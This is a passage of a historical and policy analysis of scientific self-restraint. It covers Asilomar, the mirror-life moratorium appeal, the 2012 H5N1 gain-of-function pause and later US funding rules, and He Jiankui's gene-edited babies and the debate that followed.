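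The guest list supports part of this complaint. Berg chose the participants, and nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists who promised to publish nothing until the end. The scientists were not the obvious experts on infection. When Anderson asked which members of one panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted to having little experience. The French participant Philippe Kourilsky later noted the absence of ecologists with a broad view. The agenda covered laboratory hazards but left out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes.

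Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's lasting legacy is its approach to self-regulation, more than any particular rule. Later scientists have copied this approach, including the flu researchers who paused their own work in 2012. The danger is that the people who stand to gain from a technology decide which of its risks deserve discussion.

Berg defended the omissions as deliberate, saying that time was short, safety was the urgent concern, and the applications that raised ethical problems were still speculative. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, also credit the meeting with starting a public discussion of science policy that was still going on twenty years later. This is partly true, though much of the discussion began because people were angry at having been left out. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Gilbert worked, banned some of the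 research until early 1977, and members of Congress introduced a series of bills that never became law.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Scientists could compare hazards and air filters in four days, but they could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. This makes the technical judgement look cautious enough, but it does not answer the complaint about who should have made it.

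### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists made a similar request about organisms that do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, the group warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They asked colleagues not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They thought creating one would take at least a decade.

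Several signatories were among the people best able to attempt a mirror cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one and gave it up. Craig Venter, formerly of Celera, and John Glass had helped to build bacteria with synthetic genomes. The Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter signed, as did scientists from China, India, Japan and Brazil. The group also included immunologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists, so it had much of the expertise that Asilomar had lacked.

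Most of them had little to lose from the request because nobody was close to making a mirror organism and no patient was waiting for one. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules without one. Some of these molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the signatories said such research should continue.

In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee issued a non-binding recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, where much of the debate was about how far research should go before stopping. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the threat was too distant to justify restrictions. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes large mirror-image molecules, has stressed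 that this useful chemistry is different from creating life.

A limit on creating complete mirror organisms would not affect what Zhu's laboratory does today, but a limit on the steps towards them could stop work it is already doing. Limits on earlier steps would affect more scientists, so a limit on only the last step would be easier to accept now. However, it would delay the decision to stop until some team was close to succeeding.

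The 1974 letter called for a pause that scientists could end at a meeting planned for a few months later. The mirror life appeal has no such date, and anyone who wants to lift the limit must provide evidence of safety. That suits a danger that might be irreversible. It also means that the restraint has to last for decades, through changes in who can do the work and who funds it, whereas Berg's pause had to last seven months.

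## A pause among rivals who had already succeeded: bird flu research

Scientists made the mirror life appeal at least a decade before anyone was likely to create a mirror organism. Flu researchers paused in January 2012, after two competing teams had done the experiments that alarmed people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

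H5N1 was widespread in poultry in parts of Asia and the Middle East. It rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread between people, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Experiments to find out are a type of gain-of-function research, which here means giving a pathogen new or stronger properties that could make it more transmissible or harmful. Researchers might learn from the results which natural viruses to watch. But the altered virus might escape from the laboratory, or someone might use the published details to make a weapon.

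### The request to the journals

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, while Kawaoka was reaching similar conclusions. The US government had paid for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors saw that the research could be misused and consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on such research.

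In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board's members did not think the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and surveillance justified the risk of misuse. At least at first, they were less worried about possible accidents in laboratories repeating the work.

The board had no power over the journals. On 20 December the government asked them to print the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals and both teams agreed, provided that officials found a way to give those details to legitimate flu researchers, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). Physicists had withheld papers on nuclear fission in wartime, but *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential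 pandemic pathogens* finds no precedent for holding back the results of a publicly funded project after its authors had submitted them.

This request probably threatened Fouchier and Kawaoka less than it seemed to. Both would still have published their main conclusions, so they would have kept most of the credit for being first. Scientists who wanted to check or extend the work would have lost more.

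Officials never found a legal way to share the details selectively, so the realistic choice was to publish everything or keep the methods from flu researchers too. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a delay of a few months but with none of the details withheld.

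### Sixty days

On 20 January 2012, while both papers were awaiting publication, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes their letter. The researchers agreed not to do any research leading to H5N1 viruses that were "more transmissible in mammals", or any experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. They did not offer to delay publication.

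Paul Keim, who chaired the biosecurity board, promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka. They modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA pause of 1974. The pause was voluntary, but Fouchier, one of its two most important members, joined reluctantly and under pressure. He acknowledged that the organisers were worried the government might stop their research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said on the day of the announcement. At the end of the year, in an NPR interview carried by WFDD (2012), he said he had always been "one of the opponents to this moratorium". Other flu researchers and officials had persuaded him that there had to be a pause.

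Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded both studies, said researchers had been concerned about a moratorium with no end date. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board and the head of CIDRAP, correctly doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting of flu experts, who recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the end of the pause now depended on several governments instead of a fixed date.

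### Who lost a year

Fouchier and Kawaoka already had the results that mattered most for priority, and the pause did not prevent them from publishing, so neither man risked being scooped on the original finding. They did lose time on their next experiments. Fouchier, for example, wanted to know whether strains from other countries could also become airborne, and he thought the work was urgent.

Signatories who had hoped to get the same kind of result were worse off. They could not start, and after June 2012 they could read exactly how the leaders had succeeded but could not use the methods. The pause kept Fouchier and Kawaoka ahead while it lasted. In 1974, by contrast, Boyer and Cohen had agreed to wait before they had made much use of their lead. It is hard to tell how many experiments the flu researchers gave up, though only a few countries had laboratories doing this work.

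The small number of laboratories made the pause easier to keep. US agencies also promised to observe it, so it affected scientists they employed or funded, including those who had not signed. A laboratory that had not signed and had its own money was free to continue. NPR reported that none of the signatories resumed when the original 60 days ran out.

### The case for starting again

By October 2012 the leaders wanted to end the pause. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that the published studies had made further work more important. The studies suggested that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and viruses in nature already had some of the necessary changes. More experiments would show how easily the remaining changes could occur and what to look for in infected birds. Some governments had reviewed the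 safety conditions, and the three scientists thought it unreasonable to wait for all the others.

This is a good argument for doing the research at some point, but a weaker one for doing it soon. Fouchier and colleagues conceded that the work might not have immediate applications. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, doubted that flu surveillance or vaccine production needed such experiments. He also asked how many laboratories would eventually do them, since ten or a hundred would create more chances of an accident than two.

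The pause ended on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. In their closing letter, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that the pause was meant to give them time to explain the benefits and safety measures, and governments time to review their policies. The 40 signatories considered these aims met in some countries and nearly met in others. They also told scientists not to restart in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the work. At that time, this applied to the United States and to any research it funded abroad.

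According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the researchers thought that the Netherlands and China were ready for the experiments to resume, and that the rest of the European Union was ready in principle. Canada allowed the experiments only at the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States were still reviewing their rules.

The two leaders had stopped work together but could not resume at the same time. Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines. Fouchier also received American money, but he had other funds for his laboratory in Rotterdam and expected to resume within weeks. He thought Washington might take years to decide, and WRVO's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* quotes him asking, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" Nobody broke the agreement, but only a scientist with a second funder could resume without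 waiting for Washington.

### Who took part in the debate

All the signatories now supported resuming the research, which Fouchier took as a sign that 40 of the world's leading flu experts thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But the pause had stopped these experts' own research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He complained that handpicked panellists, including scientists and funders involved in the work, had dominated the WHO and NIH meetings. He said both organisations had promised a broader discussion like the one at Asilomar but had not held it.

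*Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's paper, partly agreed in an editorial. It regretted the lack of a formal risk assessment of the kind common in the nuclear power industry. It also acknowledged a perception, justified or not, that researchers and funders had settled much of the matter among themselves.

The public had some part in the debate. In December 2012 the NIH held a public meeting on which experiments it should fund, and it accepted comments until 10 January. According to the *Nature* editorial, the pause also led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety precautions. But the researchers had said from the start that they would use the time to explain the value of their work. Richard Webby, one of the signatories, said at the end that the biggest lesson was to do this better: "That's our job, to highlight the benefits." A debate organised for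 that purpose was unlikely to seriously consider ending the experiments for good, and the researchers themselves decided when they had explained enough.

### Funders take over

The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, issued its rules for funding H5N1 research in February 2013. Over the next 13 years, the government repeatedly changed which experiments it would pay for and who decided. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces these changes up to 2024.

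| Date | Measure | Research affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Health department framework | H5N1 made transmissible between mammals; H7N9 bird flu from August | Extra review before funding |
| October 2014 | Government-wide funding pause | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No federal money, except for urgent work |
| December 2017 | Health department framework | Almost any pathogen enhanced until it could cause a pandemic | Extra review; end of the pause for this department |
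| May 2024 | Government-wide policy | A somewhat broader group of enhanced pathogens | Extra review, due to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Suspended or terminated funding |
| July 2026 | Government-wide policy | Seven kinds of dangerous result with any biological agent | Funding ban; outside review of borderline projects |

The 2013 framework required applicants to show that natural evolution could produce the virus they wanted to make. Epstein considers this the most important condition. Studying a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory offers little protection, and the research becomes the main way it could infect people. Applicants also had to show that no safer method could answer their question and that they expected to share the results widely. The last condition would have conflicted with the government's request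 in December 2011 that two journals not share results. The 2017 rules changed that condition to communicating results "responsibly".

Accidents led to the 2014 funding pause. Government laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced pathogen, but they happened at the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which should have had some of the best procedures in the country. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks objectively. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict.

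The researchers had ended their own pause after a year, but scientists could not end the funding pause, which lasted more than three years for projects supported by the health department. The funding pause also produced a risk-benefit analysis by an outside contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Critics had wanted such an analysis in 2013, but it arrived only in April 2016.

### Few referrals, then a ban

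Under the 2017 framework, officials referred few projects for review, and the department evaluated only four in seven years. It approved two that the funding pause had stopped, after changes intended to lower the risks and raise the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Some respondents probably worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If the respondents did understand it, most of this research was not being reviewed.

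The definition also caused trouble in the dispute over NIH-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to the grant, but required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul called this gain-of-function research, and Fauci denied it. Epstein notes that by the term Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required the special review. The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19, and the pandemic's origin remains unresolved. The case shows how much depends on the way a funder interprets a rule before any outside reviewer sees the project.

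The 2024 policy removed exemptions for vaccine and surveillance research and covered some pathogens that cause only moderately severe disease. It also dropped the requirement that a new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein found that change hard to explain, since without the requirement researchers could try to justify almost any risk by the knowledge they might gain.

This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to the University of Maine, the NIH said it would terminate such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about 40 projects were suspended in 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads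 slowly and doctors can treat it, which makes it very different from the airborne flu that began the dispute.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a biological agent more transmissible or helping it evade immunity. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms. If a project might produce such a result but can probably be designed to avoid it, a new review body must examine the project first. The funding agencies will set up this body, which will include officials and outside experts.

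Microbiologists object that the categories are too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit useful research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

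Researchers were still waiting to find out in late November 2026. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, which would be 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days to issue implementation guidance, which would be 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School still said in *Immediate*, its list of regulatory changes, that the projects the NIH had identified earlier were paused until the agency set its own requirements.

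### Laboratories without federal money

All these American measures work through grants, so a company or a foundation can still pay for the same work. A footnote in the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation. Britain solved a similar problem in IVF by requiring privately funded clinics to obtain a licence too.

The new policy reaches slightly beyond federally funded projects. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must report dangerous gain-of-function work that someone else is funding there, and it could lose federal life sciences grants for up to five years if it violates the policy's reporting duties. This is a serious threat to most large American universities. The government only strongly encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that not doing so may hurt their chances of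 federal funding later. The ban also excludes purely computational work, including designing new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

Foreign laboratories can avoid the policy by not taking American money. Fauci predicted in December 2012 that scientists without NIH grants would be the first to resume, under their own funders' rules. Fouchier's plans the next month proved him largely right. A strict American rule might therefore move some experiments abroad rather than prevent them, although few laboratories have the equipment and expertise to do them.

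### Whether the work became safer

Governments used the 2012 pause to review laboratory conditions, but reached different conclusions. A Dutch advisory commission found that the precautions in Fouchier's original permit, an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level, were still appropriate. Canada required the highest level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people.

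An NIH advisory committee rejected the highest biosafety level because too few laboratories could meet it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Science and Security*, the committee recommended additions to the level below. Staff would work in pairs, have access to a licensed H5N1 vaccine, and avoid susceptible birds for five days after handling the virus. They would report potentially harmful incidents to public health officials within 24 hours. A laboratory that adopted all these measures was probably safer than before, but they were recommendations, and daily practice may have differed. The H5N1 contamination at a government laboratory came to light in 2014, after two years of argument about H5N1 safety.

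The two projects approved with changes under the 2017 framework are better evidence. Reviewers altered them to reduce the risks, so both were safer on paper when they resumed. But two projects are very few, and nobody can observe an accident that the changes prevented.

Accident reports could provide more direct evidence, but the NIH's existing biosafety guidelines require them only for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, the agency proposed extending its rules to other biological hazards, including unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. Under the draft, institutions would have to report confirmed or potential laboratory infections, any incident at the two highest containment levels, and any release that might endanger the surrounding community (NIH, 2026). This would apply only to institutions that the NIH supports, and the agency was still considering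 the draft in late November. Without a fuller count, it is hard to tell whether accidents became rarer after 2012.

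## A norm that nobody could enforce: gene-edited embryos

Scientists had set a limit on editing human embryos, calling any attempt to make gene-edited babies irresponsible. As far as anyone knows, every other laboratory had held back when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, decided to make the first ones. American officials could cut off a flu laboratory's grants, but the scientists who set this limit had no similar power over He.

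His tool was CRISPR, which researchers adapted from a bacterial immune system. It cuts DNA at a place they choose, and the cell alters the gene when it repairs the cut. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first paper on CRISPR as a versatile gene editor in June 2012, and within three years a Chinese team had used it on human embryos.

### A conditional no and a conditional yes

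Junjiu Huang, who led that team at Sun Yat-sen University, used discarded embryos that could not have become babies. Most Western scientists still disapproved, and *Nature* and *Science* both rejected his paper, according to Zou, Li and Tao's *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025).

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington to discuss the limits. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, the organisers supported laboratory research on embryos but said that edited ones "should not be used to establish a pregnancy". They called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire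 possibilities* reports that the organisers said no proposed use yet met these conditions, but that scientists should revisit the question regularly.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria. These included editing only genes "convincingly demonstrated" to cause a disease, carrying out credible animal studies first and having reliable oversight, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* (2019). The committee admitted that its criteria were "necessarily vague". It left regulation to each country and did not ask for an international ban.

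Neither group wanted anyone to start yet. But the summit organisers had opposed going ahead until conditions changed, while the committee described the conditions under which it would be acceptable. The organisers had also wanted society to agree first, whereas the committee asked only for "broad participation and input by the public" (quoted by the Stanford law professor Greely, 2019, in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*), which a government could arrange without getting anyone's agreement.

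He Jiankui took the 2017 report as permission. A month after it appeared, he told a hospital's ethics reviewers that the Academies had "for the first time" approved editing embryos to treat serious disease, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*. The committee had also cautioned that the technique was "not ready to be tried in humans". When Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had helped write the report, asked him in November 2018 whether he understood its principles, he replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

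He Jiankui's project clearly did not meet the committee's criteria, because the gene he edited, CCR5, is a normal gene that does not cause a disease. But the committee had no power to rule on particular projects, so he could judge his own. In the 1970s, by contrast, molecular biologists were not supposed to use a new plasmid until the NIH had certified it.

### From application to birth

He Jiankui had trained at Rice University and Stanford, and returned to China in 2012 with a reported $6 million in start-up funding. He ran a gene-sequencing company and had published little or nothing on gene editing in embryos. In January 2017 he spoke at a small meeting in California about his work on mice, monkeys and nonviable human embryos. He concluded that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior".

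Five weeks later he applied to do it, according to Cohen's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*. In the application, dated 7 March, he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. He called the project "a great science and medicine achievement ever since the IVF technology" and noted that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. Seven people appeared to have signed their approval. The chairman of the hospital's committee had once been a director of his company. The hospital later said that the committee had never met about the project and that it suspected forgery.

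Nobody had solved the safety problems in those five weeks. In July 2017, with the trial under way, he warned another scientific meeting to proceed slowly because "a single case of failure may kill the entire field".

The first two couples came to He Jiankui's university on 10 June 2017 and agreed to take part. Six more joined later, and one of the eight dropped out. In each couple the man had HIV and the woman did not. He Jiankui took their consent himself, which is against normal practice in a clinical trial.

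The form called the project AIDS vaccine research. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that he did not tell the couples that safer methods could keep the virus from their children. Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and provincial investigators said his team had sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place. The trial may therefore have been the couples' only way to get IVF in China, which would have given them a strong reason to accept the editing.

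His medical argument was that HIV enters immune cells through the protein made by the CCR5 gene, so children without a working copy of the gene would be very hard to infect. He chose couples who had suffered from the stigma of HIV and wanted to spare their children. But the team washed the virus from the fathers' sperm before fertilisation, so the fathers were not going to infect the children. The editing could protect them only against later exposure, which people can avoid in other ways. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised the sequencing company, told him by email that he was "risking the health of the child you are editing" and feeding the stigma he wanted to fight.

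The biological case for the edit was also weak. Some people, mostly of northern European descent, are born with a mutation called delta-32 that disables CCR5 and protects them against HIV. The same mutation makes them more vulnerable to West Nile virus and possibly to influenza. Hardly anyone in China has it, so nobody knew how it would affect Chinese children.

None of the embryos He Jiankui transferred had delta-32. Lovell-Badge (2019) explains in *CRISPR babies* that they had new mutations that nobody had tested in animals, and that both twins were mosaic, meaning that only some of their cells carried the edits. He Jiankui conceded that one girl had kept a normal copy of the gene. Many researchers who studied his slides concluded that both had, which would leave both vulnerable to infection. His preliminary data suggested that CRISPR had made no unwanted cuts elsewhere in their DNA, but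 Chen and colleagues write that it did cause unwanted changes there. The girls were thus exposed to the risks of an untested alteration and may have gained nothing from it.

A first attempt at pregnancy failed, but by April 2018 a woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twin girls that October. A reporter from MIT Technology Review found descriptions of the trial in a Chinese registry and broke the story in late November, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui spoke there on 28 November and revealed another pregnancy, which produced the project's third baby.

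### Five dozen confidants

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui had hired, listed about five dozen people outside the project who knew or suspected what He was doing before the news broke. They included scientists in China and the United States, business people and, by two accounts, a district deputy mayor in Shenzhen. Ferrell later did some work for He's wife, and a long list makes He look less like a rogue, but several of those listed confirmed to Cohen what they had known.

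Many of them objected, but only in private. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped to write the 2017 report, spent about 45 minutes in January 2018 telling He Jiankui that the plan was wrong. Porteus assumed he had talked him out of it. "My regret is I didn't go public," he said, according to Cohen's *After last week’s shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies*. Going public then might have made a difference, because the first transfer had failed and the twins' mother was probably not yet pregnant, or only just.

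According to Greely, he had considered telling someone but did not know whom. A scientist who suspects a colleague in the same department can go to its head, but a professor in California had no obvious person to call at a university in Shenzhen. Greely also points to scientists' habit of keeping one another's unpublished plans confidential. This custom exists because of the priority rule and lets colleagues talk without fear of being scooped, but here it protected the man breaking the norm. A rival who reported him would also have looked self-interested and might have faced a lawsuit.

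Others learned of the project too late or did not want to know more. When He Jiankui announced the pregnancy by email, Mello answered, "I'm glad for you, but I'd rather not be kept in the loop." Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, says he had advised against the experiment, but his reply to the same news began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Publicizing the project at that stage could not have undone the editing and might have exposed the mother. A few people were more encouraging. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, thought the technique too crude but spoke to possible investors anyway.

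The summit's organisers heard rumours of the project about a month beforehand, including one that an ethics committee had approved it. They invited He Jiankui to speak. The twins had been born by then or soon would be, but the talk summary he sent did not mention them.

David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, said afterwards of He Jiankui that "we had no authority to stop him". A telephone call had been enough to make Paul Berg reconsider his tumour virus experiment because Berg took the objection seriously. He Jiankui's university could have stopped him, as Landrum Shettles's department head had stopped his IVF attempt in New York, but it said it knew nothing about the project. The Harvard geneticist George Church finds it inconceivable that the Chinese government was unaware, given how many people He had told.

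### Whether anyone else was racing

He Jiankui may not have been in a race, since nobody has identified another team that was trying for a pregnancy. Several Chinese groups had edited human embryos, and one had already published work on CCR5. In August 2017, two months after the first couples signed, a group in Oregon reported correcting a mutation linked to heart disease (Blakemore 2017, *First Human Embryos 'Edited' in U.S.*). None of these groups went beyond the laboratory. Disapproval evidently mattered to Huang, who avoided the press for more than three years after the criticism in 2015 and even then did not want to talk about it, according to MIT Technology Review.

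He Jiankui may still have believed that he had rivals. He told the meeting in July 2017 that germline editing was "going to happen in the near future". Others expected a race too. Getz, Dellaire and Baylis (2018), in *Jiankui He*, quote the CRISPR researcher Sam Sternberg as saying he had "long suspected that scientists, somewhere, would rush to claim the 'prize'". In Hill and Stein's model, suspecting a rival is enough to make a scientist hurry.

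His behaviour after the birth does not fit this very well. He had planned to announce the twins a month or two after the summit, together with a published paper. At one point he wanted to announce them around 20 November, but his staff objected and Quake tried to persuade him to wait. Ambition to be first explains his conduct better, since someone afraid of being scooped would probably not have planned to keep a finished result secret for so long.

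The norm may even have helped He Jiankui, because better-known laboratories with more CRISPR experience had not tried to create the first gene-edited babies. A newcomer could therefore be first simply by being willing to do it. When Jennifer Doudna heard his talk in January 2017, she was not impressed, partly because other groups had already done similar work.

Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise the summit and questioned He Jiankui there, thinks he wanted to be first and sincerely believed that everyone would see he had done a good thing. He Jiankui's hero was Robert Edwards, who, unlike him, published his laboratory work before he attempted a pregnancy, in Edwards's case work on human eggs. The Medical Research Council had come to support IVF because it produced healthy babies, so someone who admired Edwards could easily conclude that healthy babies would win over his own critics too.

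Chen and colleagues also blame the rewards China offered for a "world's first". State television had profiled He in 2017 as the maker of a gene-sequencing machine that beat the West's, and the government had chosen him for a prestigious talent programme. The *People's Daily* website celebrated the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began. There was money to make as well. In August 2017 he asked Lombardi to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company, and a year later he discussed opening a clinic in China with John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor.

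### Prison and the moratorium debate

He Jiankui misjudged how his work would be rewarded, because credit for a discovery depends on other scientists. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the work "crazy", and his university dismissed him. Greely urged journals, funders and colleagues to shun him, so that no ambitious scientist would see such an experiment as "anything but a suicidal career move".

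On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, one of his two co-defendants received two years and the other a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because none had a doctor's licence. China had no specific crime of making a gene-edited baby. He had told the summit's organisers that the rules against it were guidelines, not laws, and he was largely right about their legal force. The 2003 guidelines forbade implanting an edited embryo but set no specific penalty.

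In 2019 the CRISPR researchers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier joined Eric Lander, who had taken part in the genome race, and others in a *Nature* article calling for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. They still supported laboratory work on embryos and editing cells in existing patients.

The summit's organisers had already declined to go that far. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they recalled the 2015 verdict that clinical use would be irresponsible. They said trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. Victor Dzau, the president of the US National Academy of Medicine, told NPR (2018) that an outright ban "casts this huge dark cloud over the science". George Daley of Harvard Medical School argued that a few couples have no other reliable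 way to have a healthy child of their own. Most couples can have doctors test their IVF embryos and transfer an unaffected one, but this does not always work, and it can't help if both parents carry two copies of a gene for the same recessive disease.

Greely thought the dispute was mostly about the word "moratorium". Scientists had repeatedly said that nobody should create gene-edited babies until certain conditions were met, which amounts to a moratorium, and most of the countries concerned had already outlawed the practice. Charo asked whether anyone could believe that He Jiankui would have stopped if her committee had called for a moratorium.

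He Jiankui probably would not have obeyed a flat prohibition, since he had ignored his own warning. But Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who also criticised the legacy of Asilomar, thinks the Academies contributed by failing to draw a clear line. A prohibition would at least have removed the main authority He cited to his ethics reviewers, although if the signatures were forged, the citation may have persuaded nobody. It would also have made the confidants' choice simpler, because Porteus would have been reporting a clear violation rather than a disagreement about vague criteria.

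Professional bodies moved slightly in the other direction. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research changed its classification of heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed the next attempt openly. He wanted to edit a gene that causes hereditary deafness, and argued that parents, not scientists, should make the decision. According to Zou and colleagues, he had not gone ahead by 2025 because the Russian authorities had not approved it. His announcement gave them time to withhold approval, a chance the Chinese authorities did not have with He Jiankui's secret work, if they really did not know about it.

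China then gave the norm legal force. In May 2020 it added to its Civil Code an article on research with human genes and embryos, and that December it criminalized implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal. Official guidelines of July 2024 describe clinical research on heritable editing as "irresponsible and not allowed" until scientists have settled its safety and there is a broad social consensus, which are nearly the same conditions as in 2015. Zou and colleagues still find gaps, because several agencies share responsibility without a clear leader and the rules on assisted reproduction date from 2001.

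### Companies with plans for embryos

In 2025 at least three American start-ups began to talk about editing embryos for pregnancies. Two soon closed. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, Bootstrap Bio, in California, stopped work late that year, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, closed after a conflict between its founders. One of those founders, Cathy Tie, launched Origin Genomics on 19 March 2026. She had previously been He Jiankui's partner and run his social media account.

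| Company | Last reported position | What it says it will do | What it says it will not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics | Closed by March 2026 | Had planned to correct disease mutations in embryos | Had promised not to work in secret |
| Origin Genomics | Active since March 2026 | Research embryo editing; offer mitochondrial replacement if US law changes | Edit for anything except severe, well-understood diseases |
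| Preventive | Laboratory research, with about $30 million raised | Study the prevention of inherited disease and publish its results | Implant an edited embryo at this stage |

All three tried to distance themselves from what He Jiankui had done. When Tie announced the company that became Manhattan Genomics, she said it would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions", according to NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*. Preventive's founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, says the company is not working with any couple, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*. Preventive's investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Sharma, 2025, *This startup wants to edit embryos*).

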